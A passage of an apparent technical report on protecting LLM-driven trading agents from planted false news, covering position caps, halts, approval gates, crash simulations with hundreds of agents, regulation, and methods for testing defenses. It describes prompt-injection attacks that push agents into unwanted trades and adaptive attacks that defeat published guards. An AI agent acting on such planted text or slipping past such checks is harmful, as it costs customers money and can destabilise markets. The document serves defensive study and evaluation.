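| $1,000 per item | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Also $2,000 per stock per day | $2,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Also $3,000 for all positions opened on unconfirmed news | $2,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

With all three limits, a 10% fall in every affected stock costs $300. The last limit has to count positions that are still open, because a daily allowance resets each morning. The operator also needs a limit on total trading, or false posts could make the agent buy and sell the same $1,000 of stock all day and lose a little to trading costs each time.

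Cumulative caps let an attacker waste the allowance. Two false posts in the morning could use up the day's $2,000 for a stock, and the agent would then be unable to trade on a genuine but unconfirmed story in the afternoon. Confirmed news should therefore have its own allowance.

Options need a different measure of size. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price until a set date, and Robinhood announced in July 2026 that all its US customers could let agents trade options. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells one option and buys another to limit its risk. The pair can lose at most $400. If planted text causes the agent to skip the protective purchase, it can lose $9,900, even though its forecast for the stock hasn't changed. A cap on the amount spent would not prevent this, so the gate has to calculate the worst possible loss of the whole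 position before it lets the order through.

### Delays and approvals

Above a certain size, the gate can hold an order for a fixed time or send it to a person. A delay helps if the false news is exposed before the delay ends. Bloomberg began correcting the Vinci hoax nine minutes after the forged email arrived, so a ten-minute delay would have been just long enough. It would not have helped with the Emulex hoax, which lasted about an hour from the false press release to the trading halt. When the delay ends, the agent should decide again using current prices and news, because sending the old order unchanged would only postpone the mistake.

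Human approval works best when requests are rare. Wang and Saxena cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from software, and warn that someone who approves a hundred correct drafts a day is unlikely to notice the one an attacker has influenced. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that having a person check every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. It makes more sense to require approval only for orders that are large or unusual for the account.

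The approver needs to see the news item behind the order, its confirmed publisher and any record the system looked for but didn't find. If nobody answers, the gate should cancel the order. Otherwise an attacker could post a false story at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to answer, and the order would go through. The gate should also limit how many requests it sends, because a flood of false stories could wear the approver down.

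### Loss limits and halts

A loss limit stops trading once the account has lost a set amount. With a limit of $300 a day, the $1,000 position in the example would have to fall 30% to trigger it, while the $16,000 position would trigger it by falling less than 2%. The limit therefore mainly catches trades that the cap should have blocked. It has to use the broker's prices. The small agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* chooses its own stop-loss price, and planted text could change that choice.

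When an account reaches its limit, the gate can sell the position or stop trading. Selling ends the loss for that account, but it can be disastrous if many agents do it at once, as the simulation below shows. Stopping avoids that danger, but the customer still owns a falling stock, and a person has to decide what to do with it.

Trading must halt without waiting for a language model's decision. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, the most popular of the academic designs, and found that it took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. They recommend a separate set of rules that blocks new orders and cancels open ones as soon as prices move abnormally. Cancelling open orders is essential because revoking an agent's access can leave them in place, as it does at Interactive Brokers. The conditions for restarting should be stricter than those for stopping,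 so that the agent doesn't resume trading during a brief calm in the middle of a crash.

The Knight Capital failure of 2012, which did not involve a language model, shows how much damage trading software can do without an outside check. On 1 August, the US broker had 212 customer orders to fill, and its faulty system sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. Long-abandoned code had become active again on one server, and no check outside the trading software stopped it. Knight lost more than $460 million.

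### Telling the agent to be cautious

An operator can also ask the agent to trade less. The small agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes* had three trading modes. In aggressive mode it had to take a position whenever the trend was clear. In conservative mode it could trade only with high confidence and had to set exit prices very close to the current price. Wang and Saxena tried ten false news texts in each mode, three times per stock. The table shows how often the decision changed in any way.

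| Stock | Plan without an attack | Aggressive | Medium | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Hold | 73% | 63% | 0% |
| Microsoft | Hold | 83% | 40% | 0% |
| Nvidia | Hold | 43% | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | Buy | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Tesla | Buy | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| **Average** | | **70%** | **55%** | **28%** |

Conservative mode gave full protection only where the agent planned to hold, and attacks on Tesla succeeded more often than in aggressive mode.

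This setting is part of the prompt, so the model itself decides whether its confidence is high enough to trade. A false report that sounds certain can raise that confidence. A cautious setting is still worth using because it takes no effort to turn on, but it doesn't replace a limit that the model can't change.

### A guard on each action

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate guard for financial agents, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. Fixed rules score the user's request for signs such as pressure, large amounts or a made-up approval code. Other rules score the proposed action, for example for a critical change without an earlier check. A language model then judges the action as safe, uncertain or unsafe. FinHarness blocks unsafe actions, and for uncertain ones it shows the agent the warning signs and lets it reconsider.

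FinHarness also adds up the scores of the last five steps, and a total above 1 sends the action to a stronger model. In one case, an attacker wanted approval for a 20-million-yuan consulting invoice. Each step scored only 0.22, too low to cause concern, but the total reached 1.1 by the fifth step. The agent referred the case to a person after seeing the accumulated warnings. A cumulative trading cap works on the same principle.

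The test environment, FinVault, has 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests in areas such as lending, insurance and securities. The attacks are attempts to get the agent to take an unauthorized action, for example by giving it forged documents.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
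| FinHarness, always using the stronger model | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| GuardAgent, adapted for finance | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted for finance | 0.9% | 8.4% |

GuardAgent and InferAct, two guards by other researchers, stopped nearly all the attacks but also most of the legitimate work. FinHarness kept most of the agent's approvals of legitimate requests, although the agent was already rejecting well over half of those requests without it. Always using the stronger model took 646 calls to that model instead of 138.

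The timing of the check also mattered. When FinHarness judged each action only after the agent had carried it out, it approved 46.7% of legitimate requests, but 19.6% of attacks succeeded. Judging an action after seeing its result provides more information, but it can't undo a transfer or a filled order.

FinVault doesn't test trading on planted news, so these rates don't show how well FinHarness would protect a trading agent. Jia and colleagues also did not test attackers who know FinHarness's rules. In a larger set of attacks, direct prompt injections succeeded 25% of the time against FinHarness and 8% of the time against a simpler guard that used a cheap model to judge every step. A trading firm could adopt FinHarness's running total and its check before each action, but it should still enforce its dollar limits in code.

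### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena looked for such controls in 15 academic trading designs. Two human experts rated the papers with the FARSIGHT framework. Four of the framework's nine ratings assess whether an agent anticipates a market crash, reacts quickly, contains its losses and recovers. The other five cover attacks on the agent's information, instructions, tools and memory, and the harm a compromised agent could do to others.

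No design earned full credit on any of the four crash ratings, and 39 of the 60 scores were zero. None of the papers describes a halt that works without a language model. Six designs received partial credit for containing losses, but all six leave part of that work to judgment or adjustment after the fact. A zero means only that the paper doesn't describe the control, so a running system might still have it.

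Wang and Saxena audited the working code that seven of the 15 teams had released. None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, position cap or loss limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a value that the model writes into its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. FinMem and ContestTrade each include code for a protective feature, but that code never runs.

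An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much of the audit in three separate runs, which agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. It had seen the ratings of the papers, which may have influenced it. The finding that limits are missing is easier to trust than the finer ratings, because a separate search of the code also found no way to send an order to a broker in any release. These are research prototypes, so whoever connects one to a real account has to add the limits.

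Two of the releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, also run model-written code directly on the operator's computer. An injected headline could therefore lead the model to write code that runs on the same machine as the gate. The operator should keep both the gate and the broker login on a separate system that the agent can't change.

### One headline and 400 agents

A gate protects one account, but many agents may read the same false headline and sell the same stock. Wang and Saxena simulated this for one stock over one hour. The stock's true value is $100 throughout. The other investors in the simulation are value traders, who buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each agent owns 300 shares and decides every four minutes, at staggered times. Its decisions follow those that GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash made when Wang and Saxena tested them with the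 false report of an SEC investigation.

The headline appears after ten minutes. With no agents in the market, it lowers the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it causes a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, it causes a crash in 92% of runs. With 300 or more, every run crashes, whichever model the agents use. With 400 agents, the price falls by about 9.6% on average at its lowest point, and the agents' owners lose 5.2% of their holdings.

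The speed of the selling explains most of the fall in price. If 14 in 15 of the 400 agents see the headline and sell everything, they sell 112,000 shares in about four minutes, or 467 a second. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100, so they can't absorb the sales until the price has fallen by almost $6. The orders also arrive in blocks of 300 while the market is getting thinner, which probably accounts for the rest of the fall. A single seller who takes ten minutes to sell 120,000 shares lowers the price by only 2.6%.

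US exchanges pause trading in large stocks after sudden price moves, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulation, the rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the past five minutes and stops trading if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. The pause never triggered in 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales take about four minutes, so the average falls along with the price. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96, so the stock loses 8% without reaching the edge.

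### What the halts and limits changed

Wang and Saxena then applied three controls to all the agents, separately and together. The halt blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually large fall within one minute. The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

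They tested the controls on the headline and on two shocks that involve no false news. One is the large sale of 120,000 shares, and the other resembles the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell about 9% and recovered within an hour. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Large sale | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
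| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration works perfectly against the headline in this simulation because the headline has no second source. If a copied report fools half of the 400 agents, the market still crashes in 88% of runs. Adding the halt and hard limits prevents all of those crashes. With hard limits alone, the market crashes in 6% of headline runs because the agents sell before they have lost anything.

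Losses were much worse when Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% trading stop with a stop-loss that sold the position. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price ended down by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs.

The halt also stops some ordinary trading. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own orders triggered it. A less sensitive trigger reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 and still prevented the crashes.

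The controls helped even when the news was true. When the stock lost 8% of its value, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This result depends on all the agents selling at once. A single agent that sold early on true bad news would have avoided a loss, and a halt would have prevented that sale.

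### How much rests on the assumptions

The number 400 applies only to a thinly traded stock in which every agent already owns shares. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is about 1% of the 150,000 customers with agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September, but those customers would all have to own the same stock, and their agents would have to react as if they were the same model. A false story about a small company that is popular with agents is therefore more likely to cause a crash than one about Apple.

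Timing matters almost as much. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 caused one in 97%. This version is probably more realistic, because real agents don't share a clock. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400 or more. Giving the agents five different investing styles had a similar effect. The market crashed in 4% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400.

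The result also depends heavily on the value traders. Halving their number made 200 agents enough for a crash in every run, and doubling it prevented all crashes with 200 agents but none with 400. These traders always know that the stock is worth $100, and a false headline doesn't scare them. Real investors might join the selling and make the crash worse, or they might see a bargain and buy far more than the simulation allows, making it milder.

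The evidence for the agents' behavior is stronger. Wang and Saxena replaced the recorded choices with live calls to Luna during the ten minutes after the headline, and the market crashed as often as before, in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and 5 of 5 with 400. The effect of the controls was also more consistent than the crash. In all 15 versions of the market, the halt and hard limits kept the fall within about one percentage point of what it would have been without any agents.

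But every agent in those runs had the controls. A single customer who installs a halt protects their own account but has almost no effect on the stock's price. A broker could apply the same rule to all its customers' agents.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Brokers already have to apply some limits. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers broker-dealers that can send orders to an exchange or give customers this access. As Wang and Saxena note, the rule requires these broker-dealers to block orders that exceed credit or capital limits set in advance. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital. An order from a customer's own agent passes through a broker, so the rule covers the order even though it places no duty on the customer or the agent's developer. But the rule would do little to stop the trade in the account example, because the $16,000 purchase is within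 the customer's $20,000 of buying power.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, requires member firms to supervise their own business and staff under Rule 3110, and has also issued guidance on supervising a firm's trading algorithms. A customer is neither a member nor a member's employee, so these duties cover how the broker handles orders from a customer's agent, not how that agent reads the news. They apply more clearly to an agent the broker itself provides, such as the one built into Robinhood.

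The European Union is stricter with firms that trade by algorithm. Its technical standard RTS 6 requires them to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all unfilled orders. These requirements are close to the gate described here. But RTS 6 applies to investment firms, and a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account usually isn't an investment firm. A firm that runs such an agent for its clients is much more likely to be covered.

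On 23 June 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter asking SEC chair Paul Atkins about this gap, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). In the letter, Foster and Sherman (2026) point out that customers can now connect other companies' agents to accounts at SEC-registered brokers. The lawmakers ask whether the broker, the developer or the agent itself is legally responsible, and whether existing law is sufficient, as Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) explains. The letter creates no obligation for brokers or customers.

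Atkins has argued against rushing to regulate. Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that an agency that is too slow or too rigid can suffocate innovation. He has also said that the SEC will hold firms accountable for the results of the AI tools they deploy, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. This principle is easy to apply to a broker's built-in agent, but harder when the customer chose the agent, another company made the model and the broker only received the order.

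The Bank of England is more concerned about many agents acting together. In April it was running simulations of herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called on central banks to adapt fast. A report of the speech on Euronext says that the Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch could stop a customer's agent by halting the market it trades in, but that would be far too broad a response to a false story about one small company.

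Customers who connect their own agents therefore have to set most of these limits themselves. A simple way is to limit the money in Robinhood's dedicated agent account. If a customer with $20,000 puts $3,000 into that account, and the agent can't borrow or trade options, the agent can lose at most $3,000, whatever headlines it reads.

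## Testing whether a defense works

A limit on the money in an agent's account has a known effect, but the effects of filters, origin checks and teams of analysts are harder to predict. Someone has to measure them, and a careless test can make a weak defense look excellent.

### The test in order

The tester first keeps the model version, the prompt, the market data and a saved feed of genuine news the same, and varies only the defense. The feed should include reports of sudden events, such as arrests and resignations, because a defense is most likely to block those by mistake. Some cases should start with the agent owning the stock, so that false bad news can cause a sale.

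Next, the tester runs the agent repeatedly on this feed without an attack and counts how often its decision changes. The stock agent that Wang and Saxena tested never changed its decision in 150 such runs, but 12% of Lu and Zhang's forecasts crossed the 50% line by chance. The tester should repeat this step with the defense switched on, because a defense that uses a language model adds its own randomness.

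The third step is to run a placebo test with neutral items about the same company, as long as the planted ones and in the same place. Without this test, Lu and Zhang's results would overstate how much stronger upward attacks are than downward ones. Five false articles raised forecasts by 21.5 percentage points when the attacker wanted them higher and lowered them by 9.7 points when the attacker wanted them lower. But five neutral articles also raised forecasts by 3.6 points, and correcting for that gives effects of 17.9 and 13.3 points. Wang and Saxena ran no placebo and acknowledge that their success rates describe the effect of the whole added block of text.

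The tester adds the attacks only after that. They are unlabeled, and they are formatted and placed like ordinary headlines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared unaffected by false news until Wang and Saxena removed the label and moved the item to the top.

Finally, the tester measures attack success and false positives at every setting of the defense. Most defenses have a threshold, such as the trust score below which they block an item, and a stricter threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate news. Suppose filter A lets 20% of attacks succeed at a false-positive rate of 2%, and filter B lets 10% succeed at 8%. These figures don't show which filter is better. If B lets 35% succeed when loosened to a 2% false-positive rate, A is better for an operator who can't accept a higher rate.

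### A standard harness and its two reference points

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena describe a test harness, a program that runs every defense against the same attacks under the same conditions. Each defense sits between the news feed and the agent. It may read the agent's market data, compare sources or cap the size of a trade. The harness calculates how many attacks still succeed, how often the defense interferes when there is no attack, and how both figures change with the threshold.

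The harness includes an example defense with three stages, each of which a tester can replace or remove. The first stage is a text filter that marks each item as pass, warn or block. The second stage gives the item a trust score based on the market indicators, a table of companies and agreement between sources. The last stage caps the trade's size in proportion to that score. Wang and Saxena publish no results for this defense.

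Two systems serve as reference points. The undefended agent has an attack success rate of 61.7% and a false-positive rate of 0%. The star team, in which an aggregator combines three analysts' reports, has an attack success rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of about 0%.

These figures come from different tests. The star team's test used only eight stocks and five texts, and it did not count changes in quantity. The undefended agent's rate on that test was 75%, which is the fairer baseline for the star team.

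Wang and Saxena also suggest that a text filter would improve on the star team if it halved attack success with at most 5% false positives. If they mean half the undefended rate of 61.7%, then by their own figures the filter would do worse. Attacks would succeed about 31% of the time, more than three times the star team's rate, and the filter would also block more genuine news. It might still be worth using because it is faster than a team of agents.

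### How many true stories a filter blocks

When planted items are rare, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate can block far more genuine items than planted ones. Suppose a feed carries 10,000 items a day, five of them planted, and the filter detects 90% of planted items. Each day it blocks, on average, 4.5 planted items and about 500 of the 9,995 genuine ones.

| False-positive rate | True stories blocked per day | True stories blocked per false one caught |
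|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 111 |
| 1% | 100 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, fewer than one in 100 blocked items is false. Spending two minutes checking each blocked item would take a person almost 17 hours a day. The example also assumes an attack every day. If attacks came on only one day in 20, the filter would block about 2,200 true stories for each false one it caught.

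A narrower filter blocks far fewer true stories. Suppose only 100 of the day's items report a sudden event at a company the agent trades, and all five planted items are among them. With a 5% false-positive rate, a filter that checks only those 100 items blocks about five true stories a day, roughly one for each false story it catches. Its false-positive rate on such stories may be higher, though.

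### What 15 successes out of 15 show

Wang and Saxena's false arrest report changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks, in all ten repetitions on each. The true success rate across similar stocks could still be below 100%. To find the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, they solve for the rate *p* at which 15 successes out of 15 would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*p*¹⁵ = 0.025

This gives a *p* of about 0.78, so the interval runs from 78% to 100%.

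Treating all 150 runs as independent would raise the lower end to 97.6%, which is far too confident. The ten runs on Apple used the same prices, the same news and the same false report, with very little randomness in the model. Once the first run has succeeded, the other nine will probably succeed too. They show that the model is consistent about Apple on that day, but add almost nothing about other stocks. A standard formula for the effective number of independent runs is

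*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* the number per stock and *ρ* the correlation between runs on the same stock. If repeated runs always agree, *ρ* is 1 and the 150 runs are worth only 15. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 27.

Even 15 may be too high, because the stocks were all tested on the same trading day and market-wide news affects them together. Wang and Saxena also singled out the arrest report after seeing the results, as one of the two most successful of 25 texts. A fair check would test the same text on new trading days.

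The same calculation applies to defenses. If a defense stops an attack on all 15 stocks, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 22%. To show that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 72 independent cases with no successes. Showing that it is below 1% takes 368. The star team's false-positive rate of about 0% is based on eight decisions, so the true rate could be as high as 37%.

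### Attackers who know the defense

Adding test cases doesn't help if the attacks are too easy. Many published defenses have been tested only on attacks that existed before they did, and not on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who could study each one and keep improving their attempts. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero.

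| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark outside text, or repeat the user's request after it | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording to the prompt | 96–98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Uses a later version of SecAlign's training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
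| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defenses and 2% against Meta SecAlign. In a subset of the tests, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of cases, while a group of human participants succeeded in all of them.

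The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the defenses faced different tests. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers two advantages that someone posting on a stock forum would usually lack: plenty of computing power and, when the defense was a detector, access to its confidence score.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, who sees only which attempts succeed and has six rounds to improve them. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 28%. Against DataFilter, which removes suspicious instructions, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

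The results depended heavily on how precisely the user had described the task. PIGuard let through 17% of attacks when the request named the action and all its details, but 54% when the user let the action depend on what the agent read. The second case applies to a trading agent whose customer has told it to trade on the news.

Defenses that restrict the agent's actions did better. Progent checks each tool call against rules outside the model, and DRIFT holds the agent to a plan based on the user's request. Attacks on Progent, DRIFT and ROPE succeeded at most 11% of the time on every type of task. However, on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information, which would keep a trading agent safe but prevent it from trading. ROPE's result also needs an independent check, because several of the researchers who tested it had built it.

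Progent has had one small independent test. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2% with a small open model. Their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. It was probably not very strong, since it did worse than the fixed attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as a single small data point. Ma and colleagues achieved a 7.7% attack success rate against Progent with GPT-4o-mini.

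A convincing test therefore needs attackers, including some humans, who know the defense and can revise their attempts after each failure. The tester should state how many attempts the attackers had and what they could see, because PIGuard's rate was 71% in one study and 28% in the other. Nasr and colleagues also warn that a language model is an unreliable judge of whether an attack succeeded. Trading tests can easily avoid this problem, since ordinary code can compare the orders. If nobody breaks the defense, other attackers might still succeed.

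None of these studies used false news. An adaptive attacker using false news would be a writer who knows which publishers the agent trusts and how many sources it requires. Wang and Saxena wrote their texts in advance, so both of their reference points describe fixed attacks. They tailored one attack to a team of agents, but they chose the debate team, which already followed 97% of the untailored attacks. How well the star team would resist a tailored attack is unknown.

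### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack can change nearly every trading decision yet cost the account almost nothing. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na and colleagues measured both effects with a simulated account that starts with $100,000. The account puts all its money into the stock at that day's closing price when the system decides to buy, and sells all its shares when the system decides to sell.

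For each attacked day *i*, they changed only that day's decision, reran the whole period and calculated

*m*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ − *V*₀

where *V*ᵢ is the final value of the account with the changed decision and *V*₀ its value without an attack. A failed attack counts as zero. The success rates below count only changes to the exact trade the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Success rate | Average effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
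|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions for a researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Fake order to the risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions in social media posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news articles | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| New instructions for the trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The fake order to the risk manager succeeded almost every time, but the typical success cost the account nothing. A decision to buy has no effect if the account is already fully invested, and a decision to sell has no effect if it owns nothing. Successful attacks on the trader usually lost the account money, but a few large gains made the average result positive.

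These amounts are small because each rerun changes only one day. A sustained attack did far more damage. Without an attack, the team of GPT-4.1 analysts that decided by majority vote beat holding the stocks by 12.3 percentage points over the quarter. That lead fell to 0.3 points when an attacker planted false articles throughout the quarter to get the team to buy.

Even under sustained attack, the success rate was a poor guide to the loss. Hidden instructions in social media posts caused the team whose analysts revised their reports to make the purchase the attacker wanted 28% of the time, and that team lost 6.5 points of return. The team with a single decider made the purchase more often, 33% of the time, but lost only 1.5 points.

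A test should therefore report both figures. Reporting the size of the position the attack created also helps, because an operator can use it to calculate the loss from any future price move.

### Past prices, trading costs and TraderBench

Tests on past prices can mislead if the model saw those prices in training. A model that remembers a stock's rise may ignore false bad news about it, which the tester would mistake for caution. Na and colleagues avoided this by using data from January to March 2026, after their models' training data ended. The news archive should also exclude articles from after the forecast date. Lu and Zhang dated each article by when a crawler collected it rather than by its printed date, and confirmed that none of the 10,000 articles their system retrieved came from after the forecast date.

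The simulated trade must also come after the news the agent uses. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agent decides with information available at one day's close and trades at the next opening price. Na and colleagues let the agent use information from the trading day and trade at that day's close, so it could use news published that evening, after the trade.

Their simulation also leaves out commissions and slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price an order gets, so it understates the losses from attacks that cause frequent trading. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate slippage of $5 to $20 on a $16,000 trade in a thinly traded stock. At $16 a trade, 40 unnecessary trades would cost $640, or 6.4% of a customer's $10,000, even if the price never moved.

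*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for financial agents, deals with some of these problems. It draws on a large archive of real cryptocurrency prices, so testers can keep switching to periods that a model hasn't seen, and its trading simulator includes slippage. The study scored 12 models on returns, risk and the share of winning trades. Each model traded on the original prices and on three altered versions, one of which contained false signals aimed at common trading strategies.

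Seven of the 12 models scored between 32 and 34 out of 100 on every version. Yuan and colleagues think these models probably followed a fixed strategy, such as hardly trading, so false signals didn't change their trades. Three others traded actively and scored about 47 throughout. Gemma3-27B had the best score on the original prices, 62.7, but fell to 34.2 when the researchers added random noise. Each model had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

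TraderBench alters price data and doesn't plant news, so a steady score is not evidence that an agent resists a false report of an arrest. Its results show why a tester should also count how often the defended agent trades. A defense can achieve a very low attack success rate just by stopping the agent from trading.

### Monitoring an agent in use

Tests cover only the attacks someone thought of, so the operator also needs records that can link a live trade to the news behind it. The log should number every incoming item and keep the original page, the result of the origin check and the cleaned text. For each decision, it should record which items the model read, the exact prompt and model version, the market data, the agent's positions, the proposed order and what the action gate did with it. If several agents work as a team, the log should also include their messages to each other. In Wang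 and Saxena's tests, the false story appeared in such messages even when the team didn't trade, so the messages can reveal an attack that failed.

With these records, the operator can rerun a decision without a suspicious item. The item's influence is

*E* = *P*(trade | all items) − *P*(trade | all items except *i*)

where *i* is the item and each *P* is the share of reruns that produce the trade. If the agent sells in 19 of 20 reruns with an arrest report and in one of 20 without it, *E* is 0.9 and the report almost certainly caused the sale. With GPT-4o-mini, the 40 reruns cost about two cents. The operator can then rerun the account without that trade, as Na and colleagues did, to find what it cost.

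Replay can miss an attack that uses several copies of one story. If two posts report the same false arrest, removing either one leaves the other, and the agent still sells. The operator should therefore group all items that make the same claim and remove them together, along with any notes about them in the agent's memory. The operator should also replay large trades within a few days, because a provider may change or retire the model.

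Someone has to suspect a trade before replaying it, and a profitable account raises little suspicion. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, repeated false good news about Microsoft left the account with $503 more than it would have had without it. The false news also increased the account's largest fall from its peak by 16.7 percentage points.

An operator can run a second copy of the agent that makes only simulated trades and reads only confirmed news. A difference between the two agents' trades is a better warning sign than the account's balance. If the live agent keeps buying a stock that the copy leaves alone, unconfirmed items are driving the purchases, whether or not they make money. Some of those items will be true, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, but it gives the operator a short list of trades to replay.
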